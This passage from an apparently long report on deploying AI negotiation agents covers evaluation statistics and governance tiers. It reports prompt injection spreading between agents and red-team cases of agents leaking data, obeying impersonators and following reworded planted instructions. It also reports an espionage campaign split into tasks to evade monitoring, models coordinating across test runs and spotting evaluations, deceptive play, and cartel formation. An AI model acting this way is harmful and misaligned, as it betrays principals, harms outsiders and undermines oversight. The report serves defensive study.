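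The defence is to count only offers and acceptances that are signed and visible to all parties. Everyone would then see the grocer's two conflicting promises, and the toolmaker's agent could ask to see the brewer's signature. A signature proves who made a statement, but not that it is true or that the signer will act on it. The grocer could still publicly sign a false claim that it needs 50. Making parties keep their promises also requires enforcement, such as the deposits and contracts described earlier.

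### When a stronger agent simply waits

A capable agent may gain an advantage without lying. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5 mini in a two-party supply negotiation. GPT-5.2 gave up 35.2% of the surplus as the seller, while GPT-5 mini gave up 52.3% when the roles were reversed. The stronger model gained mainly by negotiating longer and delaying agreement.

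The mismatch barely affected the total value of the deals, so a measure of joint efficiency wouldn't show it. The people in Project Deal whose agents ran on a weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage.

A cap on the number of rounds might reduce the advantage of patience, though the paper doesn't test one for that purpose. Giving every party a model of the same general ability also wouldn't be enough, because when models came from different developers, their capability ranking alone didn't predict which would get more of the surplus. With three parties, the weaker agent might find an ally or face two stronger agents at once, and these two-party results can't show which is more likely.

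### Instructions hidden in a message

An agent deceived by a bluff still works for its own principal, but with false information. In prompt injection, an attacker instead tries to give the agent new instructions by putting them in something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a draft lease. If the attack succeeds, the agent follows those instructions as if its principal had written them. This can happen because a language model receives its principal's instructions and everyone else's text in a single stream, with no reliable way to distinguish which instructions it should follow.

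An injected instruction can also spread between agents. Suppose the brewer's agent reads a manipulated draft and passes parts of it, including the instruction, to the toolmaker's agent. If the toolmaker's agent trusts its negotiating partners more than strangers, it is more likely to follow the instruction than if it had read the original draft. The instruction can also spread through shared documents and stored memories, sometimes remaining there for weeks before it has any effect.

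*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' use of tools to misplaced trust. One attack in the survey planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time.

An agent's risk of receiving injected text rises with the number of counterparts. If each one independently has a 5% chance of passing on injected text, the risk is 5% with one counterpart and 37% with nine. The risk could be higher if the counterparts also pass injected text to one another.

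### Live agents among strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how live agents treat people other than their principals (called "owners" in the study). For two weeks in February 2026, 20 AI researchers tried to mislead agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open model. The agents had email accounts, access to shared chat servers, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Many of the failures would matter in a negotiation, although these agents weren't negotiating.

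| What the outsider did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Asked for a list of emails and claimed it was urgent | Handed over 124 records, and later the text of nine unrelated emails |
| Asked for a Social Security number, then for the whole email containing it | Refused the first request but sent the email uncensored |
| Took the owner's display name in the same chat channel | Noticed that the account ID was wrong and refused |
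| Took the owner's display name in a new private channel | Obeyed, deleting its memory files and reassigning administrative access |
| Rejected every remedy for a privacy breach as inadequate | Made larger and larger concessions, and finally agreed to leave the server |

An agent might repeat the pattern in the second row by refusing to state its principal's reservation value but forwarding a spreadsheet that contains it. The last row resembles hard bargaining because the agent answered each rejection with a bigger offer, though it refused to delete its whole memory file. As soon as its owner said it could stay, the agent also dropped its promise to leave.

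In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added instructions to it. The agent refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until it complied. The agent removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted. In a negotiation, a shared draft that one party can edit after the others have read it would create the same vulnerability.

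A researcher posing as an agent's owner got the agent to email its whole mailing list a false accusation against a named person. In a negotiation, one deceived agent could damage a party's reputation with everyone else in the same way.

The agents resisted other attacks. One refused to broadcast a disguised instruction to other agents and recognised several variations on the attempt. Two others rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the chat account that was supposedly stolen, and then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. Their conclusion was right, but they would have reached the same one if the account really had been stolen.

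These cases show what can go wrong, but Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often it does. They also gave the agents more access than the default settings do, and ignored the software's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message such agents directly. A company that followed the advice would probably avoid some of these failures, but agents that negotiate with other firms have to accept messages from outsiders.

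One defence is to treat incoming text as data. For the warehouse, a separate program could reduce every message to a site, a month and three rents, and pass only those fields to the agent that decides. An injected instruction could then at most produce a strange offer, which the agent can reject. The program that reads the original messages should have no access to the principal's reservation value and no power to sign.

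This protection covers only what fits into the fields. If the toolmaker wants to explain why it needs September, or the brewer suggests sharing vans, a language model has to read the text, so the risk returns. Chu also argues that a control in one part of a system can't detect an attack on another. A filter for incoming messages would therefore miss an instruction already in the agent's memory.

### Which attacks can engineers prevent?

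Better software cannot overcome Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, Mailath and Postlewaite's result, or the impossibility of an efficient auction that resists false names. Designers can only choose which condition to give up. For the warehouse, they might use the middle date for the opening, tolerate an occasional false ranking in the choice of guards, and keep the consent rule because it works fairly well with only three parties. The auction result depends on bidders being able to use several names, so reliable ownership checks would remove that problem, but they would not prevent collusion between separate firms.

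Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of agents built on language models, not a bug that developers can fix, because these models don't reliably separate instructions from data. No theorem in this section proves that prompt injection is unavoidable, and a different kind of model might separate the two reliably. Until such a model exists, a principal should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can reveal or sign.

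Many of the other failures are ordinary engineering faults, such as an agent recognising its principal by a display name, accepting a claim of support without a signature, or forwarding a confidential email to a stranger. Developers should fix these first because they are the easiest to exploit. Anyone can change a display name in a few seconds, but a party gains from submitting a false ranking only if it guesses well how everyone else will vote.

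## Evidence needed before relying on the agents

Fixing the easiest faults makes an agent harder to fool, but its principal still has to decide whether to let it negotiate. One overall score isn't enough for that decision, because an agent may do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, some of the agents described earlier reached a deal in nearly every game, but did so by accepting less than their minimums. The principal needs separate evidence for each of the claims below.

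| Claim | Measure | Baseline | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps to its principal's limits | Share of offers outside the limits that it accepts | Ordinary code that compares each deal with the minimum | It signs a single deal outside the limits |
| It finds feasible deals | Share of solvable games that end in a feasible deal, and share of the possible joint gain | A solver that knows everyone's values, a simple programmed negotiator, and people | It does no better than the programmed negotiator |
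| It withstands a hostile party | Its principal's loss compared with the same game among honest parties | The programmed negotiator under the same attack | An attacker gets it to reveal its reservation value or obey a planted instruction |
| It doesn't harm outsiders | Change in what customers and other outsiders get | The competitive outcome, calculated by a solver | It agrees to fix prices, or outsiders lose more than a limit set before the test |
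| It leaves a usable record | Share of planted errors that investigators trace and reverse in time | The same errors in a negotiation run by people | Nobody can establish who signed which terms, or an error becomes permanent before anyone can catch it |

### How to measure each claim

An evaluator should measure how often an agent violates its limits when it has the chance to. An agent that signs two bad deals in 100 games seems 98% reliable, but if only four of those games included a bad offer, it failed in half of the games where it could have. Under majority rule, the evaluator should look at the agent's own votes, because its principal can lose even when the agent votes correctly.

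Limits can also change during a negotiation. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers and then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A good test would lower the limit halfway through some of the runs. It would also last as long as a real negotiation, because models get worse at keeping information private in longer conversations. In an older study that Reid and colleagues cite, models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tests, despite explicit instructions not to.

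For joint gains, the evaluator can compare a deal $d$ with the best feasible deal $d^*$:

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i(d) - \sum_i r_i}{\sum_i u_i(d^*) - \sum_i r_i}.$$

In the warehouse negotiation, the three firms net 60 in total without a deal and 140 with the best one. A north deal that nets them 60, 30 and 20 therefore scores (110 − 60)/(140 − 60), or 63%. Two south deals can both score 100% while one nets the grocer 70 and the other 40, so each principal also needs to see its own gain. The solver provides the upper limit for this measure, and the programmed negotiator provides the lower one, which can be hard to beat. In the six-party building game, a simple program found acceptable deals more often than GPT-4o mini did. The people in the comparison should get the same score sheets as the agents and earn more for better results.

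A test against a hostile party needs an attacker who knows the defences and has time to adapt. Human performance is also a useful baseline. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on Werewolf, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. Language models playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play. This suggests the models were worse than people at spotting deception, better at deceiving, or both.

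Before testing for harm to outsiders, the evaluator should list the relevant outsiders and the harms that count. The list should include higher prices that customers pay because suppliers agreed on a price, but not a supplier's loss of a contract to a cheaper rival, which is a normal result of competition. The evaluator should also give each group of outsiders a score sheet like the ones used for the parties.

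The evaluator can test the record by planting errors in some runs and asking investigators who don't know about them to find the agent and step responsible. Tracing can fail because the logs are incomplete or because the decisive step is hard to find in them. Reid and colleagues point out that sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs won't help in those cases, so the principals have to agree in advance who will bear the loss.

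### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Testing each agent alone takes little effort and can rule out bad ones, but a group can fail even if all its members pass. Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, argues that many safety properties don't carry over from agents to groups. One example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers used Claude to split the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to separate Claude agents. Each agent saw only its own task, and Anthropic's monitoring didn't detect the overall purpose.

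The same thing can happen in a negotiation without any attacker. Suppose the grocer uses two agents. One can read the grocer's reservation value but can't send messages outside the firm. The other can write to the brewer and the toolmaker but can't open the grocer's files. Neither can leak the reservation value alone, so both pass the test. But if the first includes the number in a note to the second, the second can pass it on to the brewer or the toolmaker.

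*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. The proof represents each agent as a set of capabilities and adds rules of the form "$u_1$ and $u_2$ together make $f$ possible". If one agent has only $u_1$ and another has only $u_2$, neither can reach the forbidden outcome $f$ alone, but the pair can. Approving each agent separately therefore does not guarantee that the group is safe. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old.

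In a sample of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, Spera found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. This shows that such dependencies are common, but not that they are often dangerous. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, so independent confirmation would be useful. The framework also suggests that, if someone has written down the rules, code can pool the permissions of all the agents and quickly calculate everything they make possible together.

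*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has a similar result for agents that can request programs, some of them dangerous. It constructs pairs of agents in which neither agent ever requests a dangerous program on its own, whatever its input, but the two together do. Like Spera's proof, this shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, in which the agents acted as a consultancy or built software. The teams achieved business goals better but followed their ethical instructions less closely. Agents working on one part of a task lost track of the constraints on the whole task, and well-behaved agents didn't correct the others. An evaluator who measured only business results would have preferred the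 teams. The agents in each team shared a goal, so the study doesn't show what happens among rivals.

Connections between systems also need testing. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a service that forwards an agent's requests to a second service. If someone plants an instruction in the second service's reply, the first can deliver it to the agent, which cannot check where it came from. The grocer's agent could pick up such an instruction from a freight-price service that buys its data elsewhere.

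An evaluator has to test together the agents, tools, permissions and protocol that the parties will use. Reid and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as delayed replies, malformed messages or an agent that stops responding, to see whether the group contains the damage or spreads it.

### Too many line-ups to test

The parties may not know which models the others will use. If each of six distinct seats can hold any of five models, there are

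$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

possible line-ups. Testing each one 300 times would take about 4.7 million runs. A principal that has already chosen its own model still faces $5^5 = 3{,}125$ line-ups. When a developer replaces one of the five models, 11,529 of the 15,625 line-ups change, so almost three-quarters of the work is out of date.

Careful selection greatly reduces the number of line-ups to test. There are 15 pairs of seats and 25 ways to put models in each pair, which makes 375 combinations. Each line-up covers 15 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 line-ups, and a well-known mathematical design achieves this minimum. A similar design covers every way to fill any three seats with 125 line-ups.

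These designs find problems that depend on two or three particular agents, but they can miss a failure that needs four, such as one in which two agents form a pact, a third goes along with it, and a fourth doesn't notice.

Evaluators can also choose line-ups at random. If 300 random line-ups produce no failures, the average failure rate across all line-ups is probably below 1%. But 156 of the 15,625 line-ups could still fail every time without raising the average above 1%. A hostile party that knows one of these failing line-ups could try to create it by choosing its own model after the others have announced theirs.

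### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this equal to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 1\%.$$

If an agent completes $n$ test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is approximately $3/n$. After 300 such runs, the evaluator can say that the failure rate is probably no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. A single failure in those 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take around 3,000 runs without a failure.

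Runs are often not independent, however. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If an agent handles a scenario well once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add less information than new scenarios would. With batches of $m$ runs and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs in the same batch, the effective number of runs is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 0.3$ and $m = 10$, this is 300/3.7, or about 81. The table shows how the bound changes for 300 clean runs in batches of ten.

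| Correlation within a batch | Effective runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

If no run fails, the evaluator can't calculate this correlation from failures and has to use another result that varies, such as the share of joint gains, or failures from an earlier version of the agent. Running 300 different scenarios once each avoids most of the problem.

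Agents may also pass information between runs that should be separate. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. If agents can do this, 300 runs may be closer to one long experiment than to 300 independent tests.

Test results can also mislead when there are repeated attempts to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a company tests ten such agents, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A developer who changes the prompt and retests after every failure also gets repeated chances to pass by luck. The final version needs to be tested on scenarios that nobody used during development.

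These calculations apply to ordinary use, where difficult cases turn up by chance, but an adversary looks for them. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who finds a wording that works can then reuse it. For hostile tests, the time, skill and access that a successful attack required are more informative than an average failure rate.

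An agent may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result alongside evidence that the model can recognise evaluations. Reid and colleagues describe a partial check, in which the evaluator changes only whether the instructions describe a test or live use. A difference in behaviour is a clear warning, but finding none doesn't rule out the problem, because the agent may recognise the test from other clues.

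### Who can run the tests?

The available evidence depends on who controls the other agents. The table shows how it differs across the three tiers of governance that Reid and colleagues distinguish.

| Tier | What a principal can test | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The whole system, in a copy of its real setting | That organisation |
| Several organisations share an agreement | Its own agents, and the whole system in a joint exercise | Each organisation for its own agents, and the agreement's operator for shared rules and records |
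| Open environment with no central authority | Its own agents against simulated or hostile counterparts | Each organisation for its own agents, and nobody for the whole |

A firm can misjudge its tier. If it builds a booking agent for human customers and some customers start using their own agents, the firm no longer governs every agent in the system. The same happens if its agent follows a link to a private channel that another party controls.

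The three warehouse firms are in the middle tier. None of them can inspect the others' agents, so tests with invented counterparts depend on guesses about how the real ones behave. In a joint exercise, the firms would bring the agents they plan to use into a shared test environment, with invented score sheets so nobody has to reveal real values. The parties can also agree to keep their models and prompts fixed, which reduces the coverage problem. Six parties that do this have one line-up to test instead of 15,625.

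Joint exercises can also reveal misunderstandings. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's and a supplier's agents share a coffee order with the delivery date "03-07-2026" and the quantity "18". The buyer's agent reads this as 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The order passes a format check because both fields are filled in correctly. A shared vocabulary prevents this misunderstanding by defining each date format, unit and commitment before the negotiation.

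A dispute clause covers the errors that remain. It should state who decides, which records count as evidence, and how long a party has to cancel. Without it, each principal can claim that its own agent followed the agreement, and the logs may support every claim. Because people resolve disputes more slowly than agents act, the parties need a delay between signing and delivery if they want to stop an error before it does damage.

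In an open environment, a firm can't require unknown parties to join an exercise, but it can limit what its agent may do, test the agent against capable attackers, and repeat the tests as the market changes. A good result from six months ago may be weak evidence if dozens of new agents have arrived since.

### Published tests and standards

Developers still publish few tests of groups of agents. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks. One was Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation in which competing agents formed cartels. The other was a set of basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.

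That count is slightly too low. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes results for a team of agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The team scored 86.57%, compared with 83.73% for the best single-agent set-up. But the agents were all searching for the same answer, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a rival. None of these tests has agents negotiate a joint agreement on behalf of several principals, so a buyer can't use them to support most of the claims above.

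Standards bodies and governments have issued more material, but Reid and colleagues present much of it as guidance for single agents. This material includes a governance framework that Singapore published in January 2026, advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and a list of the ten main security risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The international standards ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 cover how an organisation manages AI and its risks. AIUC-1, a newer standard for agents, requires firms to log the whole chain of agents' actions.

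These documents can help a firm organise its testing and keep better records, but a certificate for good management doesn't show that an agent will refuse a bad deal. Reid and colleagues conclude that the field still needs standards for evaluating groups of agents and shared test environments where several organisations can enter their own agents. They mention a programme by ARIA, a British research funder, as one attempt to meet this need.

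### Scheduling for five offices

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose a company has five offices, each with an agent that helps schedule joint meetings. The company controls all five agents, and staff can move any meeting until the evening before.

In this example, the agents make 1,000 bookings a year, and each booking saves 50 minutes of staff time, worth about €33. A bad booking costs €200 in wasted time, so the agents are worth using if they fail less than about 17% of the time (33/200). To show that the failure rate is below this threshold, the company needs 18 independent runs without a failure, or about 67 if the runs come in batches of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each batch. If it completes 300 of these batched runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.7%, or at most about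 37 bad bookings a year. Those would cost €7,400, against savings of €33,000.

This standard is attainable, and live use would soon add more evidence. The company should still compare the agents with an ordinary calendar program, which can list every free slot without error. If most meetings only need a free slot, the language models add little besides cost. They become useful when someone writes something like "mornings are difficult this month, but I could manage one if the Lisbon office can't do afternoons".

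Some errors are harder to reverse than a wrong booking. If an agent explains that a colleague is busy because of a hospital appointment, that disclosure can't be undone, so the agents should see only whether a person is free, not why. The calculation also assumes that failures are spread over the year. If all five agents misread the change to summer time, hundreds of meetings could be wrong on the same morning, so the company needs a way to restore the previous day's entire calendar in one step.

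### A binding contract among six firms

Suppose six firms are negotiating a three-year supply contract, each with its own agent. Using agents would save each firm €20,000 in negotiating costs, but a bad clause could cost it €2 million. For a firm to break even on average, the failure rate could be no higher than 1%. Showing that the rate is that low takes 300 independent runs without a failure, or 1,110 in the correlated batches described above. Showing that the expected loss is at most a tenth of the savings would take about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

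A firm that signs one such contract in three years also can't rely on averages. The scheduling company can absorb 37 bad bookings, but one bad contract may ruin a small supplier. And the contract is hard to undo, because some of the firms may have bought materials, hired staff or turned down other customers before anyone notices the error.

If the six firms keep their agents unchanged and run a joint exercise, they could complete a few thousand runs. Writing hundreds of scenarios that resemble the real negotiation would be harder. Invented score sheets may leave out the issue that causes trouble, such as a clause on port closures. The firms also can't learn from these runs how a principal would instruct its agent once real money is at stake.

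Current evidence doesn't justify letting agents sign such a contract by themselves, but it can justify giving them narrower jobs that people can check, such as proposing packages, looking for changes that help all six firms, or finding conflicts between clauses. Ordinary code can compare each draft with a firm's limits and record the signatures. Before a person at each firm signs, the firms should have a shared vocabulary, a dispute clause and a period in which any of them can cancel.

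A successful joint exercise could justify letting the agents settle small changes within the contract, such as moving a delivery by two days. The exercise should include planted errors and attackers who know the system, and the firms should repeat it whenever one of them replaces its model.

### Can staged use replace testing?

A manager could reasonably object that nobody will ever have enough evidence for an important deal. Companies hire people without 300 trial runs, then give them small tasks, limit their spending and check their work. Reid and colleagues write that demanding complete evidence can keep agents in the experimental stage indefinitely, because an assessor can't list everything a general-purpose agent might do. They suggest organisations could instead approve an agent's individual plans, or let it earn trust over time like an apprentice.

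Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, also recommend staged testing, which starts in simulation and gradually increases exposure to real consequences. This works well for the five offices. It works less well when the other parties can adapt, because they may build up a good record on small deals and then cheat on a large one, as the sellers of the fake painting did. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal.

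The comparison with an apprentice is also limited because an apprentice can lose the job over a serious mistake, and usually knows it, while an agent faces no such penalty. A developer can also replace the agent's model overnight, which makes much of its track record irrelevant.

**Capped stakes.** A cap on each deal doesn't limit the total loss. If an agent may sign deals of up to €1,000 and signs 500 before anyone notices a shared fault, the firm could lose €500,000, so it also needs a cap on the total value of its open deals. An agent could also get around a cap by splitting a large purchase into small ones, so the code should add up deals with the same counterpart. Even a well-designed cap protects only the firm that sets it. A cartel can overcharge thousands of customers by a few cents each without any single sale reaching the cap.

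People who approve agents' deals miss more errors when they have too many to check. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to trust the system, approve requests by reflex and gradually lose the skill to spot errors. If 5% of proposed deals are bad and a reviewer catches 90% of those, the bad deals that get through make up 0.5% of all proposals. If the reviewer catches only half at the end of a long day, that share rises to 2.5%. A firm can measure this by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer finds under a normal workload. If the catch rate falls, the firm should slow the agents down or add reviewers.

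The six-party contract involves only one approval per firm, so fatigue is less of a problem, but the reviewers may share a blind spot. Suppose a delivery clause would hurt all six firms, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing. If they work independently, the chance that all six miss it is one in a million. If they all rely on the same agent's summary and it leaves out the clause, none of them will see it. Each firm should give someone enough time to read the contract itself and the authority to refuse to sign, even if the other five firms have approved it.
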